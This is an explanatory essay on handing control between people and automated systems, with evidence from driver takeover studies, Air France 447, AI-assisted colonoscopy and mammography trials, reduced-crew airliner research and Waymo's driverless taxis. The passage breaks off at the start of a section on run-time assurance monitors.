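Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway while the driver reads. At some roadworks the lane markings disappear, and the handover goes through seven steps:

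1. The car detects that it is reaching its limit.
2. It alerts the driver.
3. She looks at the road.
4. She works out what is happening, including where the other cars are and how fast she is going.
5. She decides whether to brake, steer or carry on.
6. She acts.
7. She steadies the car and drives on.

If the car fails at step 1, it never alerts the driver, and she has to notice the problem herself. Step 7 can fail even when the driver responds promptly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

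Drivers can have their hands on the wheel several seconds before they understand the traffic around them. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people in a simulator, some of whom read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. After heavy distraction, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs of awareness of the traffic. A driver who swerves around an obstacle after seven seconds may therefore not know whether there is a lorry beside her.

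A glance at a mirror is an imperfect measure of whether a driver understands the situation, because she could look without taking anything in, or realize she must brake without checking the mirror. The 12 to 15 seconds matter most when she has to change lanes.

### How long drivers take

Most studies measure takeover time only up to step 6, when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took the longest when they had a 60-second countdown, and hardly any time when they only had to brake at a bright red stop sign.

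Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean that the driver was struggling. In studies that compared two conditions directly, a larger time allowance added 1.35 seconds to takeover time on average. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. Many experiments test the same person repeatedly, so their averages may underestimate how long a driver takes the first time.

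Zhang and colleagues point out that the average also leaves out drivers who never responded, and that crashes may come from extremely slow responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. Nearly all the studies used simulators. The researchers therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 mph. Eriksson warned that giving drivers only about seven seconds in routine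 conditions could make them swerve or brake harshly, creating a new danger.

Cars on the road may give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested real cars in situations beyond their limits. In the scenarios where the cars drifted out of their lane, the signal to take over came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left the lane and 0.47 seconds before another did. The paper compares these times with the average of 2.72 seconds, which it describes as the minimum generally considered necessary for a safe takeover. This comparison understates how late the warnings came, because many drivers need longer than the average.

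If the request comes this late, the driver's only real protection is to be watching the road already. But supervisors often miss a machine's errors, and in Kuehn's simulator even drivers who were monitoring the car reacted later than those who were driving it.

### A time budget at 100 km/h

The time budget is the time between the alert and the point where the machine can no longer cope. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres every second:

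| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Warning before a car left its lane | 14 m |
| 2.7 s | Average takeover in the meta-analysis | 76 m |
| 7 s | Hands and feet in place after heavy distraction | 194 m |
| 15 s | Mirror and speedometer checked | 417 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 714 m |

Suppose the car's sensors pick up a stationary lorry 250 metres ahead. The car takes one second to confirm what it is, travelling 28 metres, and then alerts the driver. She starts braking seven seconds later, after another 194 metres. She has 28 metres left, but hard braking takes about 48 metres to stop the car, so she hits the lorry at about 65 km/h. If the car had braked just as hard as soon as it confirmed the lorry, it would have stopped more than 170 metres short of it.

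The driver could avoid the lorry by changing lanes instead, but she would need to know what was beside her. If finding out takes 15 seconds and the lane change takes four, the car would have to detect the lorry about 560 metres away.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommend giving drivers anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds to take back control. They propose setting this time budget separately for each handover, as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, takeovers took an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds beyond that.

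A longer time budget isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The harder problem with the proposal is predicting how long each driver will need. Takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers far slower than the rest, and a car that classes one of them as average will give her too little time. The buffer therefore has to allow for prediction errors as well as the time needed for the manoeuvre.

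### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 would have needed more than extra time. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with two copilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit, when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure its airspeed. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the measured speeds then stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections.

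The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over without reliable speed readings, at an altitude where the aircraft needs delicate handling. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for that failure. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither pilot mentioned it. Correct speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew did not recover. The descent from cruising height to the Atlantic took four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and all 228 people on board died.

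The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". A lack of training in high-altitude handling made the problem worse.

The pilot acted within seconds but never completed step 4 of the seven. He could tell from the disconnection that he was flying, but not what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning also became confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected its own data, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had landed safely after their probes iced over, so the handover was survivable, but an airline couldn't count on surprised pilots to work out the fault while their instruments disagreed.

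### Which flying skills fade

Long use of automation may have left crews less able to do that reasoning. Skills fade without use, some faster than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

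In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automatic aids off. The group's instrument scanning and handling of the controls were rusty but mostly sound.

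The pilots had more trouble with the thinking. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading on the climb. They could still tune the radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart and work out what came next.

The researchers also blocked the simulated airspeed system, a failure similar to the one on Flight 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false speeds until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, most lowered the nose at the first warning. They knew they were in an experiment, which probably reduced the shock.

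Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them when their minds drift. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots, something else could also explain the link, such as some pilots being more careful in general. The researchers had no earlier tests of the same pilots from before they used automation, so the 1971 study is better evidence that skills decline. This study is more useful for showing where working pilots' skills are weak.

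### The colonoscopy study

Doctors may also perform worse when a machine's help is missing. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it routinely.

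The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the change and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

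The study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned centres to adopt AI. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, although the difference remained after adjusting for age and sex. The study also can't rule out the effects of other changes at the time, such as heavier workloads, because it didn't include similar centres that never adopted AI. According to Ynetnews, the centres randomly assigned later examinations to use AI or not. This makes it less likely that doctors kept unusual patients for the unaided group, but it doesn't make the two periods comparable.

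Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the program pointing things out. The centres introduced the program in late 2021 and the study ended in March 2022, a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". Lessons in recognising adenomas would do little to correct such a habit.

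Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in their study, where doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Together, the two results suggest that a loss of skill is possible but not inevitable. A hospital that depends on doctors working unaided when the program fails should keep measuring their unaided detection rate.

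### When a handover cannot be the safety measure

Handover cannot be the safety measure if the person doesn't have time to complete all seven steps of recovery, which involve more than touching the controls. In that case, the machine must prevent the harm itself by reaching a safe fallback state, or it should not operate in those conditions.

The rule excludes a half-second warning before a car leaves its lane. It also excludes the handover 250 metres from the lorry, although a driver who happened to be watching might stop in time. Flight 447 is a harder case because four and a half minutes seems like enough time to recover. The aircraft had no automatic way to keep flying without airspeed readings, so giving the pilots control may have been the least bad option. In that case, the rule would have required the airline and the manufacturer to show in advance that ordinary crews could recover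 when that failure came without warning, or to make the failure much rarer. Airbus and Air France had begun replacing the probes two days before the accident.

The strict rule is justified even though most drivers take over successfully, because a time budget that suits 90% of drivers leaves 100 in every 1,000 without enough time. Small experiments can't show that failures are rare. Even if all 60 drivers in a study took over in time, the true failure rate could be nearly 5%.

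The rule still allows the car to ask for help. In the lorry example, the car should brake and alert the driver at the same time, so that a quick driver can improve on the car's response and a slow one is still safe. In some situations, asking may be pointless. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two groups of researchers who found that drivers could almost never regain steady control and recommended that the car stop without asking them. Pilots woken from a nap also need extra time, which matters for plans to fly with fewer crew.

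### Gradual handover, briefings and practice

A gradual handover gives the person time to catch up. An automated car might warn of roadworks two kilometres ahead, prompt the driver to put down her book, and hand over the steering only once she has looked at the road. Some researchers recommend staged requests like this. There is little direct evidence, but in a handful of studies drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster.

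Returning the controls one at a time has its own risks. When Casner's pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 target speeds if they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 if they controlled everything themselves. The researchers suspect that the pilots did not fully understand how the throttle behaved without the autopilot. Giving warnings and information in stages is therefore safer than returning closely linked controls separately, unless tests show that people can manage a mix of manual and automatic control.

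A briefing helps with step 4. Before handing over, the machine could state what has failed, what it was doing and what needs attention first. The best evidence for briefings comes from handovers between people. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% after nine children's hospital training programmes adopted a structured way of handing patients to the next shift. The study had no control group, and hospital staff had minutes for each conversation, so the figure can't be applied to cars. A driver may only have time to use a short message such as "lane blocked, brake". Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating where the danger was did not speed up takeovers, though they may still help drivers respond well.

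Some evidence supports regular manual practice, provided people practise the right things. Drivers take over faster the second time, and brief manual control helped the people in Parasuraman's 1996 study. But in Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failed instruments no better than those who hadn't. The researchers think such training may cover only a few familiar faults. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate still fell.

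Nurses whose program adjusts noradrenaline would probably preserve the wrong skill by working the pump by hand once a month, because they are more likely to forget how to work out why a patient's blood pressure has fallen. The hospital could have them treat a simulated patient without the program's help, with a different cause each time, such as a misplaced sensor or internal bleeding, and it should time them. If they regularly take four minutes to find the cause and the patient can safely wait only three, more alarms won't make them fast enough, and the hospital should keep a nurse in charge of the dose throughout.

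## Putting a machine in a person's place

If a person can't take over in time, an organisation may give the machine that person's job instead of relying on a handover. Regulators then usually ask for an **equivalent level of safety**, meaning the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. EASA, for example, has set the objective of an "equivalent or higher level of safety" for flying large airliners with fewer pilots.

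### The equivalent-level-of-safety test

To apply the test, an organisation lists everything the person did, then shows what now does each task and how well. Written procedures are a poor guide to what belongs on the list because they leave out a lot of the work people do. A taxi driver steers and brakes, but she also shuts a door that a passenger has left open, follows a police officer's hand signals, and gets out to look when she feels a bump.

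Some gaps in the list are only a nuisance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has paid delivery workers to close doors that passengers left open, because the cars won't drive off until someone does. Other gaps lead to injuries. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally sensible after a crash, but a driver would probably have known that someone was under the car.

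A complete list usually shows that the machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, so the organisation also has to add up the effects. Expected accidents are the sum, over all the situations that can arise, of how often each one arises and how often it ends badly:

| Situation (invented figures) | Times per million trips | Accidents with the person | Accidents with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
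| Sudden obstacle | 100 | 0.5 (0.5% end badly) | 0.2 (0.2% end badly) |
| Unusual fault | 10 | 0.1 (1% end badly) | 0.3 (3% end badly) |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The machine passes overall, although it is three times worse at handling unusual faults. But if those faults arise 20 times per million trips instead of 10, the totals become 0.7 for the person and 0.8 for the machine, so the machine fails. The result can therefore depend on how often events occur that hardly anyone has seen. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the machine to match the person in every situation, but that test would reject some machines that would save lives.

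The organisation also has to choose a fair comparison. A driverless car may be safer than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving, but less safe than a sober professional.

### Breast screening with one reader

In breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI.

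In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This is a simple form of the routing described earlier, except that a radiologist looked at every mammogram. Radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. The program therefore replaced one of the two readers on most mammograms and assisted the other.

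Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the final result in January 2026:

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

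Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the extra detection did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. These include cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

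The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, an 18% rise, is just inside that limit. The result therefore meets their criterion, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. In a group this size, a 20% rise would mean about 19 more women with an interval cancer. Setting the limit there meant judging that saving almost half of the reading work could justify that risk.

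MASAI also provides some evidence about how people read images once a machine has sorted them, a question that the retrospective test of CoDoC left open. The group as a whole missed no more cancers than the limit allowed, even though a radiologist who reads alone and sees a low score might look less carefully. The trial took place in one part of Sweden with one program, so a clinic with less experienced readers can't assume the same result. A second reader may also provide useful feedback, because when two readers disagree, each learns what she might have missed. A radiologist who mostly reads alone gets less of this feedback, and two years of follow-up may be too short to show whether that matters.

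*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Nora Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger German study that found a similar gain in detection but gives weaker evidence that AI caused it. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The program labelled some mammograms as normal, and it raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same.

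In PRAIM, each radiologist chose whether to open an examination in the AI viewer, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers did so. Women were not randomly assigned, so if radiologists tended to choose the viewer for particular kinds of image, the groups would differ before anyone read them. The researchers adjusted for the program's own assessment and for which radiologists read the images, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for choosing the viewer. The published results also did not include data on interval cancers.

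PRAIM is better evidence for assistance than for replacement, because two radiologists still read every mammogram. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which suggests the program is a useful check on a reader. The program labelled more than half of all examinations as normal, but neither study tested leaving those without any reader, which a screening service might be tempted to do.

### One pilot awake in an airliner

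Long-haul airliners carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, only two pilots would fly some of these routes, and during the cruise one would sleep for up to about two and a half hours while the other flew with the autopilot on. Aircraft manufacturers brought the idea to EASA, which commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR.

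Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, applied the equivalence test situation by situation. They took events such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what the second pilot now does in each and what would do it instead. Some of the main gaps were:

| What the second pilot does | Proposed replacement | Remaining problem |
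|---|---|---|
| Checks decisions and actions | Automatic checks, and the lone pilot checking herself | Systems can check only predictable tasks, and people can repeat their own mistakes |
| Notices that a colleague is ill or drowsy | Sensors, a button to press regularly, or visits by cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a colleague |
| Helps at once in an emergency | Automation, until the sleeping pilot is ready | She may still be impaired after waking |
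| Takes over while a colleague uses the toilet | Manufacturers plan to allow breaks but gave no details | The lone pilot may need to go before the other is alert |

Current rules allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, so a flight can already have short periods with only one alert pilot. The proposal would make these periods longer and a planned part of the flight.

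#### Lost cross-checks

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews tried the arrangement in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit as if to rest, and the other pilot called him back when a passenger fell ill or a hydraulic system failed.

In one run, a passenger had a heart attack and the lone pilot turned towards Lisbon, overlooking that strong winds had closed the airport. He noticed only when the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together, and they then chose Faro. The mistake would have added a few minutes of flying, but finding it during the approach would have been more serious. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because the aircraft sounded a second warning.

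These errors are examples of what a second pilot might catch. They can't be used to estimate how many more errors a lone pilot makes, because no crew flew the scenarios with both pilots in the cockpit throughout. A second pilot can also make the same mistake. In another crew, the captain himself first picked Lisbon after returning, before the pair settled on Rabat. Going through the options again together seems to have helped, and an airline could require this whenever a pilot returns from sleeping.

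The lone pilots also had to either decide alone or lose time waiting for the captain. They chose a diversion airport without the captain in six or eight of the 18 runs, and the crews later changed two or four of those choices (different parts of the report give different counts). One pilot who waited after the double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain, although the aircraft's instruction was to land as soon as possible.

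Workload depended heavily on the problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical lone pilot rated mental demand at 3.0 with the sick passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures, and two of the nine rated the failures at 10. Several pilots said the A350's automation had made the failures manageable and they would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

#### Sleep inertia

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 900 km/h covers about 525 kilometres. Under the proposal, a pilot who has just woken should not fly or take part in decisions until the inertia has passed.

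Pilots may not follow a rule that makes a returning captain wait before helping. In the A350 trial, the wait was 15 minutes. Five of the nine captains broke the rule during the medical emergency and six during the hydraulic failures, for example by calculating landing distances or joining the decision. They had not really slept, so they had little reason to wait. But captains might also break the rule after real sleep, because they are responsible for the flight and may misjudge how alert they are. Several pilots thought a fixed waiting time would be unrealistic in a real emergency.

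In a second trial, the resting pilots could sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator, as reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake his colleague early because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the fire 40 minutes after the planned end of the rest.

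Both groups took about the same time to deal with the fire. The trial compared only three crews with two, too few to rule out even a large delay. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act and his colleague put out the fire alone, so the similar times partly reflect how well one pilot coped without help.

In some emergencies, even a few minutes would be too long. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask in that time, and Rutten and colleagues could not establish that this is feasible.

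#### Incapacitation

The pilot who is awake may also become ill or fall asleep. Simons (2025), in *Reduced Crew Operations*, warns that a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness might not be able to wake her colleague. The machine would then have to detect the problem, keep the aircraft safe and sound the alarm.

The final report sets the standard for detecting an incapacitated pilot at what a colleague can do. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. The target is rough because it comes from one old study, but a visit from the cabin crew every 15 minutes would still be far too slow. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next visit would come seven and a half minutes later on average, and such visits are impossible on cargo flights, which have no cabin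 crew.

A button that the pilot has to press regularly would detect a collapse sooner, but it might miss a pilot who is confused and still pressing it. A colleague can notice sweating or a strange input and ask a question. According to the final report, no available instrument detects every form of incapacitation, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes or other intrusive sensors.

Drowsiness is probably the more common problem. In the project's survey, European pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and many answers probably described tiredness. In the A320 trial, pilots reported more fatigue and boredom while flying alone than before or after, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The trial started before dawn, which would have made anyone tired, but long-haul crews also fly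 at night.

Accident records show that a second pilot can save a flight when the other is incapacitated. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US figures for 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airline flights, there were 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. These figures probably overstate the difference, because accident data can leave out lone pilots who recovered and landed. They also predate automatic landing systems such as Autoland.

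#### Not demonstrated, but not shown to be unsafe

The project concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is different from finding the arrangement unsafe. The trials were too small to estimate accident rates, and manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The researchers could identify what those systems would have to do, but could not determine whether the systems do it.

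The study also did not add up the gains and losses as the table of invented figures does. In the A320 trial, the pilots whose rest was not cut short slept an average of 99 minutes. They might be more alert for landing, when errors are especially dangerous, but the researchers could not tell whether the arrangement would reduce fatigue overall. The burden of proof is still on the manufacturers, because they want to remove a safeguard that already works.

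EASA wants manufacturers to prove "smart cockpit" systems, including monitoring of pilots' alertness, in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls before it decides on reduced crews. According to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, the agency has postponed its target for that decision from 2027 to 2030.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*, a peer-reviewed paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes of any type that caused a suspected serious injury or death. The confidence interval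 for the 85% figure was wide (39% to 99%) because there were so few serious crashes.

#### Building the human benchmark

The researchers built the human benchmark in several steps:

1. They counted crashes in police records for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They kept passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and left out motorways, which the taxis' passenger trips did not then use.
3. They divided the crashes by the estimated number of miles people drove there.
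4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
5. For injury crashes, they added an allowance for those that nobody reports to the police, about 32% according to a national estimate.

The last step can't explain the result, even though it makes human drivers look worse. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the allowance for unreported crashes multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without it, the 96% reduction at junctions would still be about 94%.

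The choice of human driver for the comparison matters more. The benchmark covers every driver on those streets, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing human drivers on ordinary trips would reduce injuries, but it is less useful for deciding whether to replace careful professional drivers.

Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Waymo, but the company has to report its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of the figures. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims for damage or injury to others instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26. Waymo was involved in both studies, but they measured harm differently and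 found safety gains of roughly the same size. Neither covers enough miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

#### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, for instance when it's unclear whether a road is closed. A person looks through the cameras and answers the question or suggests a path, but the car keeps driving itself. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. They can't watch every trip, so the car replaces the driver, with a form of deferral added. The car's software determines when to request help, and the help is useful only if the request comes at the right time and someone answers quickly and correctly.

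On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that answers were delayed, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Thousands of human drivers can each decide what to do at a dark junction at the same time, without waiting for an answer. That independence was another part of the replaced drivers' work that nobody had written down.

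Remote staff can also be wrong. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In Austin, the school district recorded repeated cases of Waymo taxis driving past these buses. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of one case from January 2026, the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

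#### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA had opened an investigation into the school bus cases in October 2025, and Waymo recalled the software of just over 3,000 cars in December. Some of the Austin cases happened after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. These failures would not have appeared in the crash comparison, because no car had hit a child. A machine can therefore have an excellent crash record while repeating a mistake that will eventually hurt someone, so investigators also need reports of near misses and broken traffic rules.

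On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school. Besides reacting quickly, a careful driver may slow down near a school before she sees any child.

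### Why the evidence differs

Screening has the strongest evidence partly because its outcomes are common enough to count. MASAI recorded 600 cancers at screening and 175 between screenings, and random assignment probably made the two groups of women similar. Injury crashes are also common enough to count, but nobody randomly assigns trips to human and driverless cars, so researchers have to build a benchmark. Fatal airliner accidents are so rare that no practical trial could compare one pilot with two by counting them. Manufacturers therefore have to show that each replacement for the second pilot works, so the missing details about their systems are especially important.

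The cases also differ in what people can undo. If interval cancers rise, a screening service can return to double reading within weeks, provided it has kept enough radiologists. A later screening or a symptom may reveal a missed cancer, though sometimes too late. Waymo can quickly change the software in its whole fleet, but that doesn't undo a crash. An airliner over the ocean can't stop while someone works out what to do, so its crew needs protection that works the first time.

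Each result can justify only so much, depending on how much human checking remained when it was measured. MASAI supports removing the second reader from most mammograms while a radiologist still looks at every one. It doesn't support removing that radiologist, because the result depends partly on what the radiologist catches. The taxi results come from cars with no driver, so they are direct evidence about replacing drivers, but only with remote help available and on the kinds of street where the cars drove.

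EASA's plan would let airlines collect some of the missing evidence without first giving up the second pilot. With both pilots awake, an airline could compare how quickly a monitoring system and a colleague detect drowsiness. It would still have to test what happens when a sleeping pilot wakes to an emergency, first in simulators and perhaps later on flights with an extra pilot who stays awake. One pilot in the A350 trial suggested starting only in a defined area such as the North Atlantic routes, where pilots can exchange written messages with controllers and the other aircraft are flown by professionals.

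## Technical limits on what the machine can do

An organisation can also protect people even when nobody notices an error in time. It can withhold permissions from the machine, make its actions small or reversible, and install a simpler device that overrides the machine near a danger. Each safeguard protects against only some failures.

### Limits on permissions and on the size of an action

A permission limit rules out a whole kind of action. The hospital's X-ray program needs to read images and write reports but never to delete them, so the hospital can deny its account the right to delete. The records system should enforce this limit, because a fault in the program could disable a limit inside the program. Permission limits fail when a permitted action has effects that nobody considered. For example, a program that is allowed to edit a list of follow-up appointments can end a patient's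 care by removing her name.

A size limit restricts how much one action can change. Suppose the noradrenaline pump rejects any change of more than 10%. That stops a sudden tenfold overdose, but ten increases of 10% would raise the dose to about 2.6 times the original. The pump therefore needs the doctor's upper limit on the dose as well. It also needs a minimum, because cutting off the drug can be as dangerous as giving too much. Even a dose within both limits can be wrong for a patient whose condition has changed.

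### Delays and undo

Delays and undo functions give people time to reverse an error before it becomes permanent. If a program deletes old scans from a hospital's archive, the archive can hide them for 30 days before erasing them. Someone who discovers in the third week that the deletion was a mistake can still restore the scans.

Delaying an action only postpones the harm unless a person or an automatic check examines the action in the meantime. The delay can itself cause harm when the action is urgent, such as changing the dose for a patient whose blood pressure is falling. Undoing an action fails once its effects have spread beyond the system, for instance when a surgeon has already acted on a wrong report. It also fails if the program can erase the backups, so the hospital should keep them under a separate account and practise restoring them.

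### A simple monitor that can take over

Fixed limits can't cover a danger that depends on the situation. A delivery robot may safely travel at 3 metres per second along an empty corridor, but not towards a staircase. Run-time assurance deals with such dangers by checking the machine while it operates and overriding it when necessary.

A common form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A complex *primary controller* does the job, a simple *backup controller* can bring the machine to safety, and a *monitor* selects which of them controls the machine. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, which is feasible because both are simple.

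In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that run-time assurance suits machine learning because the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers needn't repeat the safety proof each time they retrain the controller. The primary controller can also be a person, as with the F-16 pilots whose aircraft pull up automatically. But the researchers warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

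#### Where the robot has to switch

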